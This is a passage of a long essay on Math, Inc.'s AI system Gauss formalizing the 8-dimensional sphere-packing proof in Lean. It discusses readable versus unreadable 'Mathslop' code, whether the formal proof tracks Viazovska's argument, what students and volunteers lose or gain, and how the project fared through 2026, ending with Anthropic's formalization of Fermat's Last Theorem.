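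Bessis anticipates a programmer's objection that code is good if it works. A company can release ugly software and find out from its users whether it is good enough, but nobody runs a Lean proof for its own sake once the kernel has accepted it. The proof sits in a repository until someone needs it for another theorem, so it has no users if nobody can build on it.

*Canonization and the Overhang*, an essay that applies Bessis's ideas to software, takes a more favorable view of disposable code. It points out that programmers often learn what they need by putting a rough version into use, and argues that both the rough version and the lasting one have value. Birkbeck had suggested something similar for mathematics in the February thread, saying that AI systems could quickly try out definitions in a kind of "mathlib beta" and people could then move whatever proved useful into mathlib. Gauss's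 code could serve as such a trial version if somebody studies it.

Bessis's description of the code is also too harsh in places. People had written or reviewed some of the 200,000 lines, and the team had checked the definitions and axioms of the dimension-8 proof, so that part had been at least partly audited, even if nobody had read it all. The team could check the axioms without reading the whole proof, which counts against the worry, raised in a reader's comment on the essay, that an unreadable proof hides its assumptions.

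The code does offer something to build on. Birkbeck wanted mathlib to have the theorem about finite-dimensional spaces of modular forms, and Gauss very probably reused parts of the dimension-8 code in dimension 24. Bessis's criticism fits the dimension-24 code better, because Gauss had no blueprint there.

Bessis cares so much about definitions because of his own research. He calls one result in an old preprint his second-best theorem, although it was easy to prove once he had the right definitions. One of those definitions later became the key to his solution of a classical problem, the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, which made his reputation. In his view, mathematicians could safely reward only theorems because anyone who proved a hard one had usually invented useful concepts on the way, but AI systems can now prove theorems without inventing such concepts.

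He supports this by citing the mathematician Daniel Litt on First Proof, a set of ten research questions that eleven mathematicians put to AI systems in February 2026. Litt found that the human authors often developed useful new objects and terminology in their solutions, while the models mostly "just plow ahead". Formalizers do something similar to the human authors on a smaller scale. The volunteers, for example, chose proofs partly for the general lemmas and theory they would have to build.

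The loss is hard to repair if, as Bessis argues, the first to finish takes all the credit. Birkbeck had raised the same worry on 4 February, five days after Han told Hariharan about the proof. He feared that people who cleaned up AI-written code would not get proper recognition, because others would say an AI had already done the work.

Bessis went too far, at least for this project, in writing that no social reward was left. The team had published one paper about the formalization by April and was planning a longer one, and the trading firm G-Research was sponsoring its weekly packathons. But the team was already in place when Gauss finished, and it had its own reasons to continue. Few theorems that an AI system formalizes will have a group like this ready to improve the code.

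Collas (2026), a mathematician at Kyoto University, makes the economic argument more generally in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*. He calls checking correctness the cheap half of the work, which machines can now do. The expensive half includes reading a proof, repairing it, teaching it and turning it into something others can build on. This work takes researchers years, and the companies that benefit don't pay for it.

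### Mathlib and "Mathslop"

Bessis expects formalized mathematics to split into two layers. Mathlib would be the intelligible one. The other, which he suggests calling "Mathslop", would hold theorems that mathematicians know to be true through proofs nobody has ever understood. He concedes that the second layer could be quite valuable. He points out that mathematicians had lived with such proofs before, including the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem and Hales's original proof of the three-dimensional sphere-packing theorem.

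Lean users had already considered building such a layer. Kim Morrison and a colleague planned a repository called "merely-true" in late 2025 but never launched it. In the February thread, Buzzard imagined a copy of mathlib that AI systems would extend and maintain, and asked how it might collapse. Several replies were about size. Joseph Myers suspected that the bloat would multiply, so that if code at each level of a theory were ten times longer than necessary, a result resting on three levels would need a thousand times as much code as necessary. Bryan Wang wondered whether the library would still fit on an ordinary mathematician's computer.

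Ballard argued that very long proofs would cause problems for AI systems as well, because a language model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. He thought AI would get better at formal mathematics if companies encouraged it to write tighter code. If he is right, canonization would matter even if no human ever read the library. Poiroux's experience lends this some support. He told Scientific American that Gauss could not yet formalize proofs in many areas of mathematics because Lean still lacked the building blocks.

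The second layer has grown quickly since Bessis wrote. Anthropic has formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in about 13 million lines of Lean, more than six times Math, Inc.'s figure for all of mathlib. Machines wrote most of it, and it isn't yet in library form. But it still depends on work that people organized, since it builds on mathlib and adapts 106 files from two earlier formalization projects.

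Other projects fall between the two layers. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (2026), a case study in using AI for mathematics, reports on a group that formalized its own papers only to verify them, and ranks this code at the lowest level of quality. The group also built a library with AI help, working slowly enough for people to understand and trust the code, and ranks the library just below Tao's publication level. Formalizing mathematics with AI therefore doesn't require working at Gauss's speed, and the division between mathlib and "Mathslop" is less sharp than Bessis predicted.

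### Which proof did Lean check?

Suppose that somebody did tidy up Gauss's code. A mathematician might still want to know whether it contains Viazovska's proof or merely some proof of her theorem. DeDeo and Duede (2026), in *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof*, explain the difference with a faulty version of Euclid's argument that there is no largest prime:

1. Suppose there is a largest prime, N.
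2. Multiply all the whole numbers from 1 to N together and add 1. Call the result M.
3. No number from 2 to N divides M, so M is prime.
4. But M is larger than N, which is a contradiction.

The third step does not follow from the reason it gives. If N is 5, then M is 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 + 1 = 121. None of the numbers from 2 to 5 divides 121, but it isn't prime, because it equals 11 × 11. The correct argument needs only some prime that divides M. Such a prime, here 11, has to be larger than N. (One could also rescue the faulty step by adding that, under the assumption in the first step, there are no primes above N that could divide M. Whether that would still be the same proof is debatable.)

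Lean has verified that there is no largest prime, but this does not show whether the faulty argument works. Many philosophers hold that an ordinary proof is correct if a corresponding formal proof exists. DeDeo and Duede reply that a formal proof's existence supports only the theorem. For it to support a particular argument, they say, its statement must mean the same as the original theorem (which they call representation), and its steps must follow the original reasoning closely enough for people to recognize the same ideas (tracking).

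Representation failed badly in an early formalization of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about primes. A faulty definition meant that no number counted as prime, so the theorem was true but empty. People guard against such errors by trying definitions on many test cases. In an email that DeDeo and Duede quote, Hariharan admitted that this testing is "certainly not foolproof" but said it usually catches the bugs when combined with careful design. Representation is well supported for dimension 8, because people wrote the important definitions and checked that Gauss had not altered them.

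It is harder to establish whether the code tracks Viazovska's proof. The blueprint uses Lee's proof of the final inequalities, so even if Gauss followed the blueprint exactly, Lean has not checked Viazovska's numerical argument for that step. In April, Hariharan and colleagues were still examining whether Gauss had followed the blueprint, and said they might replace parts of the code with new proofs.

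The wrong sign in Viazovska's paper is a real case of the problem in the Euclid example. Buzzard, Mehta and Lee found it because they followed the published argument closely. A verified proof of the main theorem could not have revealed it, since any complete formal proof must use a better bound than the printed one or avoid the step. If the dimension-24 paper contains a similar error, Lean's verification of Gauss's proof does not reveal it.

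DeDeo and Duede describe three ways to gain confidence that two proofs match: comparing their structure, tracing how each step of the original led to a step in the code, and seeing whether one proof helps to explain the other. Comparing structure is much easier when the code contains many intermediate statements that people can read than when a proof runs for several hundred lines without any. They counted about 1,362 named definitions and statements in the sphere-packing code just before Gauss finished it. Viazovska's paper has 12 theorems and propositions, 65 numbered formulas and perhaps 20 definitions, so the code had about 14 entries for each item in the paper.

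Outsiders cannot trace how the blueprint led to Gauss's part of the code. A volunteer can explain why he or she wrote a line, but explaining Gauss's lines would require a record of the run, which Poiroux declined to release. DeDeo and Duede think Avigad said "close to worthless" because the proof had no human process behind it and produced no gain in understanding. They discussed a draft with Avigad and Hariharan, so their reading is probably close to what Avigad meant, but it isn't an independent judgment of the code.

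One can argue for caring less about where a proof came from. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) imagine two identical papers, one written without AI and the other generated entirely by it, which therefore have the same mathematical content. By that reasoning, if Gauss's code matches the blueprint, a student could learn as much from it as from the same code written by a volunteer. But someone still has to establish that it matches, which is a research project in itself for code this long.

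### What a certificate is good for

Andrew Yang, another Lean user, had raised Avigad's point in the February thread, asking what value an unreadable proof without gaps had unless people doubted the statement. Buzzard answered that such proofs were a step toward AI proofs of new theorems that people cannot prove and cannot yet state in mathlib.

A few months later, certificates were already useful for new results. In *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, the writer describes receiving a 12-page counterexample from an AI model in July 2026 and refusing to read it until somebody formalized it. Four hours later, another model had produced 1,076 lines of Lean. The writer reports checking in under five minutes that the file was safe to run, compiled and stated the right theorem, without having to follow the proof.

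It was so quick partly because the statement used only concepts from mathlib, whose definitions people had already examined. If the model had invented its own definitions, the writer would have had to study them first. A certificate is therefore most useful for a theorem that can be stated using a well-curated library, so anyone who wants more certificates has a reason to want more canonization.

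The need for quick checks has grown with the volume of new mathematics. Hadari and Koberda recount that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on nearly 400 families of problems. Referees could not read that many papers in a reasonable time. The Simons Foundation describes an older form of this problem, a "trust bottleneck". Mathematicians cannot personally check every result they rely on, so they tend to trust established journals and authors they know. Formal proofs let them build on work from anywhere. Collas adds that they can check a company's proof without access to its model.

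None of this makes the certificate for dimension 8 more valuable, and the result is better understood as evidence about Gauss. Math, Inc. calls it "a historic achievement in autoformalization", a claim about the technology rather than about sphere packing. It helps such a test that the theorem was well known and certainly true, because nobody could have blamed the mathematics if Gauss had failed. Avigad judged the proof as a contribution to mathematics, so the company could accept that verdict and still regard the run as a success.

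### Whether AI can do the tidying

Gauss also did some of the cleaning, and it removed enough code to show that an AI system can find a lot of the unnecessary code in its own work. But shortening a proof is different from turning it into standard library code, and the same cleanup had deleted the theorem about modular forms that Birkbeck wanted for mathlib.

Bessis expects AI systems to learn to canonize eventually, and thinks that even a superhuman mathematician would need to. In the spring of 2026 he rated their ability as barely above zero. Birkbeck was more hopeful about modest progress, and suggested in the February thread that AI might clean up code until it was 50 or 60% of the way to mathlib's standards. Myers said that if half the work on a contribution comes after its author submits it, this would only bring the code to the point where review begins.

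By November 2026 researchers had automated one part of the job. *Paper2Lean* (2026) describes a system that formalizes research papers in batches. An AI agent then looks for definitions and theorems that express the same mathematics in different papers, merges approved candidates into a shared version, and rebuilds the affected projects. One proposed merger would combine two papers' separate definitions of the ε-enlargement. The shared version requires ε to be nonnegative only in the lemmas that need that condition, a change a mathlib reviewer might well ask for.

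This is real canonization, though of a fairly easy kind, since the agent starts from concepts mathematicians have already defined and published. Collas sees no reason in principle why AI could not propose new concepts too. He doubts that a system trained to rank them would recognize the good ones, because it would learn from existing standards, but the value of a concept depends on what people later build with it.

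If AI learns to canonize, most of the complaints about Gauss's style will become obsolete. They concern faults common to AI-written proofs from early 2026, which better tools can fix. The complaint that the certificate settled nothing applies only to theorems that experts already accept, and it would be just as true if volunteers had written the code. The record of the run is missing because of a decision by Math, Inc., and another company could decide differently.

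Part of Avigad's objection would apply even if Gauss had written perfect library code. The volunteers had joined the project partly to understand Viazovska's proof by working through it. They could study a well-written formalization afterwards, just as they could study her paper, but they would no longer have to work out for themselves why each step was true.

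## What students lose and gain when an AI formalizes first

Students have the most to lose if nobody needs to work through such steps any more. By the summer of 2026, mathematicians were worrying about this in areas well beyond sphere packing. Nearly six months after his angry account of the Gauss episode, Avigad (2026) wrote in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* that for students and early-career researchers "the future feels dangerously uncertain". He was discussing AI systems that prove theorems of every kind and did not mention Gauss.

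Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians at their international congress in Philadelphia in July. Avigad told the reporter that people earlier in their careers are generally more anxious because they are less established. The article also raises a difficulty for supervisors, who traditionally build graduate students' research skills by giving them tractable problems that AI systems are becoming able to solve.

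In South Korea, 정 (2026) reported in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다* that 25 Fields medallists had issued a statement criticizing AI companies for treating mathematics problems as benchmarks. 정 also quoted Hyunwoo Kwon, a doctoral student in applied mathematics at Brown University, who said that undergraduates and new graduate students need practice at getting stuck on exercises and struggling until they reach a new idea, and that they now have to do this with a very powerful temptation at hand.

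Kwon was talking about chatbots that do a student's exercises, whereas Gauss finished a project that students were already working on. Those students could lose the learning itself, the chance to be first with a result, or a way into a research community, and they could lose any one of these without losing the others.

### The undergraduate thesis

The most concrete loss reported is a thesis topic. According to Scientific American, the team had wanted an undergraduate to base a thesis on some of its work. The magazine does not name the student or the part of the project.

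The student may have been Tito Sacchi from Pavia, who led the work on the double zeros of *a* at ItaLean. After Gauss had finished, the maintainers wrote in their history on the Lean community blog that Sacchi would soon begin a bachelor's thesis in Lausanne under Viazovska, but they did not give its subject. If he was the student, he had lost a topic but kept a Fields medallist as his supervisor. Otherwise, at least one student was still starting a thesis with a leader of the project after the news about Gauss.

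Sacchi's formalization was still an open pull request when the maintainers wrote. His formula is for showing that the magic function has the right sign beyond √2. Gauss's proof must establish this somehow, so the theorem no longer depended on Sacchi's work.

That alone would not rule out a thesis. Undergraduates seldom have to prove anything new, and Hariharan's prizewinning master's thesis was about a nine-year-old theorem. But a thesis has to be the student's own work, which is why the team kept its repository private during Hariharan's master's year. Once a complete proof is public, an examiner has more trouble telling what a student did alone. The student could still write about a shorter proof, a more general theorem, or a comparison between Gauss's argument and the blueprint. Any of these might make a better thesis than the original plan, but they are harder for someone new to Lean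 to plan, because nobody knows beforehand how long they will take or whether they will work.

### What there is to learn from one formula

Sacchi's formula is a good example of what a student can learn by formalizing, because the argument on paper is short. Write r for the distance ‖x‖, and let g(z) stand for φ₀(−1/z)·z². The formula is

a(x) = −4 sin²(πr²/2) · J

where J is the integral of g(z)·e^(πir²z) from 0 straight up the imaginary axis without end. The first step is a piece of trigonometry:

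−4 sin²(πr²/2) = e^(−πir²) − 2 + e^(πir²)

Multiplying J by e^(−πir²) moves its path one unit to the left and replaces g(z) with g(z + 1). Multiplying by e^(πir²) moves the path one unit to the right. The right-hand side of the formula is therefore a sum of integrals up the vertical lines from −1, 0 and 1, with the middle integral multiplied by −2.

Now bend the two outer paths inward so that they meet the middle one at i and then follow it upward. The parts below i are exactly the first five integrals in the project's definition of *a*. Above i, all three paths coincide, and the integrands add up to

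g(z + 1) − 2g(z) + g(z − 1)

times the exponential. The symmetries of φ₀ make g(z) a quadratic expression in z. Its coefficients are functions that do not change when z moves by one unit, and the coefficient of z² is φ₀(z) itself. In this combination the constant and linear terms cancel, while z² becomes (z + 1)² − 2z² + (z − 1)² = 2. What remains is 2φ₀(z), the integrand of the sixth integral.

The argument works only for r greater than √2. At height t, g grows like e^(2πt) and the exponential shrinks like e^(−πr²t), so J is finite only when r² is greater than 2. The Cohn-Elkies bound requires the magic function to be zero or negative at those distances.

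A student who reads the account above carefully learns the trick that makes the formula work. To formalize it, the student must also prove what the account leaves out, that each integral converges before it is split and that the bent paths give the same values as the straight ones even though they run upward forever. Checking convergence forces the student to see where √2 comes from. Other parts, such as Sacchi's lemma about shifting an integral, teach very little about sphere packing.

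Formalizing teaches mathematics, but it also involves a lot of bookkeeping. The project's best evidence that formalizing teaches something a reader would miss is the wrong sign in Viazovska's paper.

### Whether a finished proof stops anyone learning

Every student on the project was working on a theorem that Viazovska had already proved. "We were simply two curious people who wanted to learn something," Hariharan told Scientific American about how he and Viazovska began. If her published proof did not make the exercise pointless, a second proof, written in Lean and much harder to read, probably does not either.

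A student can delete one of Gauss's proofs, put `sorry` back and try to fill the gap. In some ways this is a better exercise than the original task, because the student knows that the statement is correct and that a proof exists. Everything the proof depends on is also already in place, whereas the newcomer who picked a lemma about modular forms in August 2025 had to wait nearly three months for the groundwork. Lean still checks each attempt immediately, so the student doesn't need a teacher to find out whether an argument works.

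The student's only remaining reason to do the exercise is wanting to learn. Avigad thinks this matters a great deal. He writes that mathematicians are mostly drawn to the subject because they enjoy thinking, and that they live for the moments when they can get lost in a problem, in the shower or in a queue for coffee. It is hard to find the motivation to struggle when ChatGPT can answer in seconds. The people he talks to worry less about their jobs than about losing those moments.

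That is a strong objection, but it applies to AI tools in general. In January 2026, before anyone on the team knew that Gauss had finished, Birkbeck and Hariharan were using chatbots and coding agents to write proofs for the project. A student who wanted to avoid the work on the double zeros could have tried the same tools. Gauss's code adds a ready-made answer that the student can copy without understanding.

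Kwon also said in the article by 정 that a simple problem may have several solutions, but a student who types it into a language model easily gets one answer and stops without looking at the problem from other angles. The sphere-packing volunteers often had to choose between routes. They compared a slick proof of the Poisson summation formula with a longer textbook one, and Lee's inequalities with Viazovska's. Someone who makes such a choice learns what each proof is good for. Gauss delivered only one route through the remaining steps.

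Kwon and Avigad describe what they have seen and felt but offer no measurements, so the effect could be anything from slight to severe. To measure it, researchers could give two groups of students the same lemmas to formalize, let only one group use AI, and later ask both to prove and explain a new lemma without help. Counting the proofs Lean accepts in the first stage would not measure learning, because the group with AI would probably get many more accepted and might still have learned nothing.

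### Being first

Students can still learn from proving a lemma that Gauss has already proved, but they can no longer complete the first formal proof of Viazovska's theorem.

Hariharan, Lee and the others gained something that offset some of their loss. Hariharan and colleagues published a paper on the formalization within about two months of the announcement, partly about the collaboration between people and Gauss. It probably attracted more readers than a paper on an incomplete formalization would have. But this helps only those who had joined before Gauss finished, not a student who arrived in March.

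Avigad thinks it is misguided to see mathematicians as competing with AI. He points out that people who drive a car aren't trying to find out whether they or the car can go faster. This is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to use a tool, but it doesn't fit a student whose topic a company has just finished, because the company is competing with the student.

The same thing now happens with new theorems. In *Is mathematics about to enter the conservatory?*, McCoy (2026) describes a preprint he received the week Claude finished formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem. In it, Wang and Wu of Hunan University proved, with AI assistance, the spherical Hadwiger conjecture, open since about 1974. McCoy had long been interested in the conjecture because it greatly simplifies the proof of a small lemma he had needed in graduate school. He already had his lemma, so he lost nothing when the conjecture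 was proved. A graduate student halfway through a harder proof of the same lemma would have felt differently, even though the easier proof is better for everyone else.

András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, would not hold back the theorem for that student's sake. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he admits that he too fears for mathematicians' jobs, but says many recent statements confuse this fear with the purpose of research and the value of mathematics in education. He wants to preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but sees no case for keeping problems unsolved merely to protect a familiar way of working.

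By the same principle, if a formal proof of an unformalized theorem would be useful, nobody should have to wait two years for it so that students can practice. But Juhász wants to increase public understanding as well as public knowledge, and few people urgently needed the formal proof for sphere packing. Waiting six months for the volunteers would have done mathematics very little harm. The balance might be different for Fermat's Last Theorem, which Buzzard wanted formalized as soon as possible.

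Henry Cohn, who helped prove the 24-dimensional theorem, writes in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that academic mathematics aims at understanding and that answers, though useful, are not its main value. He argues that people cannot skip the explanations and ask only for the answers they need, because without crucial understanding they cannot work out what they need to know. If he is right, students who let AI do all their proofs will also get worse at deciding what to ask it.

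### A way into the community

Volunteer formalization projects had been unusually easy to join. A newcomer could claim a small task without a degree or an introduction, and one undergraduate who did so in August 2025 was talking to two of the project's maintainers within days. The tasks suited beginners because someone else had already written the statement to be proved, and beginners could use Lean to check whether their proof was complete. The experts needed the result, so they had a reason to answer beginners' questions and review their code.

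A student who proves one of Gauss's lemmas again still gets the exercise but misses out on most of this attention, which is the biggest loss for a beginner. Four maintainers with about 50,000 lines of new code to look through have little time to review a proof that the project doesn't need.

The project still had work for newcomers, though there were fewer tasks they could pick up in their first week. In their history on the Lean community blog, the maintainers appealed for help to "golf, refactor, generalise, modularise" and otherwise edit Gauss's code. Golfing, or shortening a proof, is a reasonable first task because Lean shows at once whether the shorter version works. Generalizing a theorem is much harder for a beginner, who has to know what mathlib already contains and guess what other people will want to use, and Lean can't check whether that guess is good.

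An older case suggests how a community can shrink when one party proves too much too quickly. Understanding AI retells it from a 1994 essay by the mathematician William Thurston. Early in his career, Thurston proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, but he was much less successful at explaining the ideas behind his proofs. Other mathematicians left the subject, and it died out. Thurston had thought people wanted answers, but he concluded that they wanted personal understanding even more.

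The article warns that AI may do this on a larger scale. If it solves the important open problems with proofs nobody can follow, younger mathematicians will have less to do at the frontier, and training their successors will become difficult. Sang-il Oum, who leads a discrete mathematics group at South Korea's Institute for Basic Science, expressed a similar fear to 정. He worried that people who run language models on huge numbers of problems at once to solve a few would cut off the subject's young shoots and leave a wasteland. Massot had used the same image in the spring when he advised young people to choose less shiny projects.

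Sphere packing is in less danger than foliations were, because Viazovska explained her proof well and the blueprint explains it in more detail. Gauss might instead empty the much smaller field of formalizing famous theorems by hand, but a student who leaves can still use Lean for something else.

### Less tedium, and students in charge of the AI

Gauss took over some work that few people would miss. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a blog post from Galois, a company that works on formal proof, repeats its writer's old joke that the dominant strategy in the field was "Proof Search by Miserable Graduate Students". The field's most impressive results had taken very clever people years of very tedious work. The writer found Lean annoying and difficult to learn, and so looked for shortcuts.

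Tedious work can be useful. It led Hariharan's group to write its tactic for complex arithmetic, which will spare later users some of the same work. But students can understand the magic function without writing six nearly identical files about six integrals. They lose little by letting an AI system write five of them, and they get to the interesting part sooner.

Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, told Understanding AI that when he wanted to use methods from an unfamiliar area, he used to face a 500-page textbook without knowing whether it would help. AI now directs him to the results he needs, and he says he reads them with more focus and motivation because he knows why he needs them. He pays $200 a month for OpenAI's Codex, which searches the literature, fills gaps in his proofs and reviews his drafts. He said he wants it "just to work on my ideas." He first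 decides what a project is about and which methods to use, then tells the AI which papers to read and which approach to follow.

This is encouraging, but Neckrasov is one student, and he used AI more aggressively than anyone else the reporter met. He was also already doing research. He must have learned a good deal of mathematics, presumably much of it without AI, to be able to picture a project before he starts. His experience is little guide to how AI would affect an undergraduate who does not yet have any ideas for it to work on. Also, not every student can spend $200 a month.

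Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal in July, expects a similar division of labor across mathematics, with mathematicians inventing theories and frameworks and AI doing some of the technical details. He expects mathematicians to change what they count as a detail as AI improves. This could be pleasant for established professors, but students have usually started with the details, and almost all the sphere-packing tasks that volunteers claimed on GitHub were details in Deng's sense. If AI does this work, supervisors will need another way to prepare students to invent theories and frameworks.

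Jacob Tsimerman, another of July's medallists, doubts that any such division will last. Tsimerman, who was about to join OpenAI's safety team, told Understanding AI that AI would very soon be far better than people at what professional mathematicians now do. He still advised students to engage with AI and to keep learning, since nobody knows how things will turn out.

Students on both sides of the sphere-packing episode had been working with AI for some time. Poiroux was a doctoral student when he helped start Math, Inc., and so was Hariharan when he tried vibe proving in January 2026. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Claimed to Verify a Proof; A Ph.D. Student Says Work Remains* (2026) reports that Hariharan and his teammates also used Claude to refine their code and explore new ideas. By then Hariharan sounded much happier than he had in the spring. He said he was "incredibly happy" that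 people were now discussing whether and how to use AI for good. He had probably gained more attention from the affair than any other student involved, so others may not feel the same.

### What Avigad wants students to learn

Avigad's August essay is more hopeful than its opening suggests. He thinks mathematicians have let their focus on getting language models to prove theorems crowd out many other uses of AI. The others, in his view, include proof assistants and carefully curated libraries, programs that search for a way to satisfy a long list of logical conditions, and neural networks that find patterns in mathematical data. Companies have spent far less on these, and he expects that mathematicians will have to develop them themselves.

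He therefore thinks future mathematicians should have a basic competence in such tools, just as doctoral students now learn algebra, analysis and topology. Some students use functional analysis throughout their careers and others never do, but all of them should know what it can do. On this view, a student who spent a year on sphere packing in Lean did not waste it, even if an AI finished the proof, because building a library and stating definitions well are among the skills he wants more people to have.

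The obstacle he describes has little to do with AI. A growing number of mostly young people can already build formal libraries or run machine-learning experiments, but the profession has treated them badly. They often have to publish in computer science, and those papers "count for nothing on job applications" in mathematics. Some have left doctoral programs and postdoctoral posts for AI companies, and undergraduates have switched to computer science. He writes that they are doing well and earning good money, though many are sad to have left, and that mathematicians need them more than they need mathematics.

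Avigad directs an institute that promotes these tools, so he has an interest in persuading departments to value them. But departments could act on his complaint without waiting for any company. A student who turned Gauss's contour argument into a general theorem for mathlib would have done difficult and useful work, yet at present a hiring committee might give that student less credit than Math, Inc. received for the version nobody could reuse.

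He also offers some comfort from history. Mathematicians bitterly resisted the abstract methods of the early twentieth century, and as late as 1964 Carl Ludwig Siegel compared the author of a modern textbook to a pig in a beautiful garden. Siegel feared that mathematics would perish before the end of the century, but it survived. This is only partly reassuring for students, because the methods Siegel hated gave young mathematicians many theorems to prove, whereas Gauss left the sphere-packing volunteers with none of the lemmas they had been working on.

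## What became of collaborative projects, March to December 2026

On 26 January 2026, when Gauss was probably already at work on the dimension-8 proof, Hariharan asked the sphere-packing volunteers to vote on topics for the next packathon. The choices were Poisson summation, the density of periodic packings, and whether the integrals in the magic function converge. When the public heard about Gauss four weeks later, none of these problems was still open. Hariharan called a special packathon for the following day, 24 February, to work out what people could still do.

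### Taking Gauss's code apart

The team decided never to merge Gauss's pull request, number 341, and turned it into a draft so that nobody could merge it by accident. Math, Inc. would split it into three smaller drafts, with Birkbeck responsible for the one on modular forms, Hariharan for the one on the magic function and Lee for the one on the inequalities. Volunteers would take a few related theorems from one draft, check and shorten them, and submit them as a new pull request. Once the maintainers had merged that, Math, Inc. would update the draft to match.

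He asked volunteers to keep each pull request to a few hundred lines, and never more than 1,000. A new definition had to come with its supporting lemmas and, ideally, a note on where the project used it. Gauss's roughly 50,000 lines would need about 50 pull requests at the maximum size, or about 170 at 300 lines each. The maintainers had so far merged fewer than half of Freer's pull requests from the winter. The plan could work at a reasonable speed only if most of Gauss's code turned out to be unnecessary.

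Hariharan also went back to reviewing volunteers' pull requests from before the announcement. If one of them was better than Gauss's version of the same result, the team would merge the volunteer's version.

Poiroux tried to split the code and reported within two days. The three areas depended on one another, so he couldn't simply separate them. Gauss had also used a newer version of Lean than the main project, and had converted its files to modules, which cannot import files that haven't been converted. He offered to convert the rest of the project automatically.

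He suggested two ways to handle the dependencies. Each draft could build on the one before, starting with modular forms, but then nobody could merge anything about the magic function until the modular forms were done. Or each draft could stand alone, with placeholders for whatever it needed from the others.

Snir Broshi, another participant, pointed out that the placeholder `sorry` can stand in for a proof but not for a definition. If someone writes `sorry` where the width of a cusp should be, Lean records that the width is a number but not which number, so nobody can prove anything useful about it. Any new definition from Gauss that was used in more than one area would cause this problem. Birkbeck thought some chains of dependent pull requests were unavoidable. He wanted to break the code into as many small pieces as possible and work up each chain.

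### How much reached the main project

The first step was to upgrade the main project to Gauss's version of Lean. Reservoir, the package index, shows that the project had done so by 4 March, six days after Poiroux suggested it.

In their April paper, Hariharan and colleagues call pull request 341 an "archived artifact". For proofs that people wrote, such as the theorem about rectangles with no top, they link to the project's main branch. For Gauss's proofs about the quarter circle and about spaces of modular forms, they link to Math, Inc.'s separate copy of the repository. Those proofs had apparently not reached the main branch.

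Hariharan and colleagues write that pull request 331 "will" prove the final inequalities by Lee's method. GitHub numbers pull requests in order, so this one predates Gauss's. Lean had already accepted a complete proof of the main theorem, including these inequalities, but the maintainers kept this step on their list because they wanted a particular proof.

Reservoir also records the size of the compiled project for some versions:

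| Date in 2026 | Lean version | Compiled size |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 4.27.0 | 24.0 MB |
| 10 June | 4.30.0 | 20.6 MB |
| 15 July | 4.31.0 | 20.3 MB |
| 5 November | 4.35.0 | 19.4 MB |
| 25 November | 4.37.0-rc1 | 19.0 MB |

The maintainers probably didn't merge most of Gauss's code. Even after shortening, Gauss's version had about three times as many lines as the code it started from, so merging most of it should have made the compiled project much larger. Instead, the compiled project shrank by about a fifth. This evidence is rough, because the size also depends on the version of Lean, and code that moves to mathlib leaves the project. The figures also don't show how many of Gauss's lemmas were merged after editing, or whether the main theorem on the main branch still has a `sorry`.

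The same list shows that someone kept updating the project for new versions of Lean, from 4.27 in January to a test release of 4.37 in late November. Buzzard had warned about this maintenance work. The proof in pull request 341 needs the same updates if anyone wants to use it with current code. Without them, it can still be checked in the version of Lean it was written for, which is enough to certify that the proof is correct but not much use to someone building on it.

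Outsiders also treated the project as unfinished. A June overview by Lean (2026) marks three other human-led projects, including Scholze's challenge, as completed, but not sphere packing. In August Hariharan gave a talk in Mumbai titled "Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation". The title lists canonization as a separate task, which his team still had to do.

According to Math, Inc., the team had expected to take another six months to finish dimension 8 without Gauss. Nine months after the announcement, the repository was still changing. Gauss saved the team much time on the certificate, but it is much less clear that it brought the readable library closer to completion.

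### Who stayed, and whether Math, Inc. helped

The packathons were continuing in April, when Hariharan and colleagues thanked their sponsor. The project's Reservoir page still lists the same four maintainers and invites contributions.

A newcomer could progress quickly under the old arrangement. Matthew Cushman, a volunteer, was still working through a Lean textbook in October 2025. By January he had a pull request on Hassler Whitney's result that a smooth even function of x is also a smooth function of x². The project wanted this result because the magic function depends only on the distance from the origin, and its formulas use the square of that distance. The April paper names Cushman among the project's most notable contributors. He did this work before Gauss finished, however, and a beginner who arrived in March would have found more editing to do and fewer proofs to write.

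Math, Inc. had promised to help keep the code usable, and in the first weeks it did. Poiroux restored the theorem about modular forms when Birkbeck asked for it, tried to split the pull request, and co-wrote the April paper. The company described using Gauss to shorten the code as only a first step toward keeping the promise.

On 31 March Lichtman also announced OpenGauss, an open-source tool. It could help volunteers apply the company's methods to their own projects, where they would decide what to prove, but it did not directly help with the sphere-packing code. Most of the recorded help dates from February to April, and the main project's compiled size suggests that it still lacked most of Gauss's code in late November.

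The team kept working on the proof, contrary to the fear Avigad reported that nobody would have a reason to revise it once Math, Inc. had taken the credit. But this team was the least likely to give up, because it had funding, a Fields medallist and more press attention than any other project of its kind.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

On 4 September 2026 Anthropic beat Buzzard to a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which an internal model had completed on a platform called prove2.me. The theorem was the last one left on a list of 100 that the computer scientist Freek Wiedijk had kept for some 20 years as a test of proof assistants. Buzzard had expected to be elated, and he congratulated the company in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog.

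*A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the work took 11 days with limited human guidance, or about 1.2 million lines a day. In January, Gauss had added about 12,000 lines a day to the dimension-8 proof, so the rate had risen about a hundredfold in eight months. Some of the increase must be padding, because more lines of code don't always contain more mathematics.

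Buzzard's project and Anthropic's model prove the theorem in different ways. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. The difficult case is when n is a prime p of at least 5. Both routes start by supposing that a solution exists and using it to build an elliptic curve, called a Frey curve:

y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ)

In the 1990s, Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor showed that this curve must come from a modular form. A theorem of Kenneth Ribet then produces another nonzero form, of weight 2 and level 2, that vanishes at infinity. No such form exists, so there is no solution.

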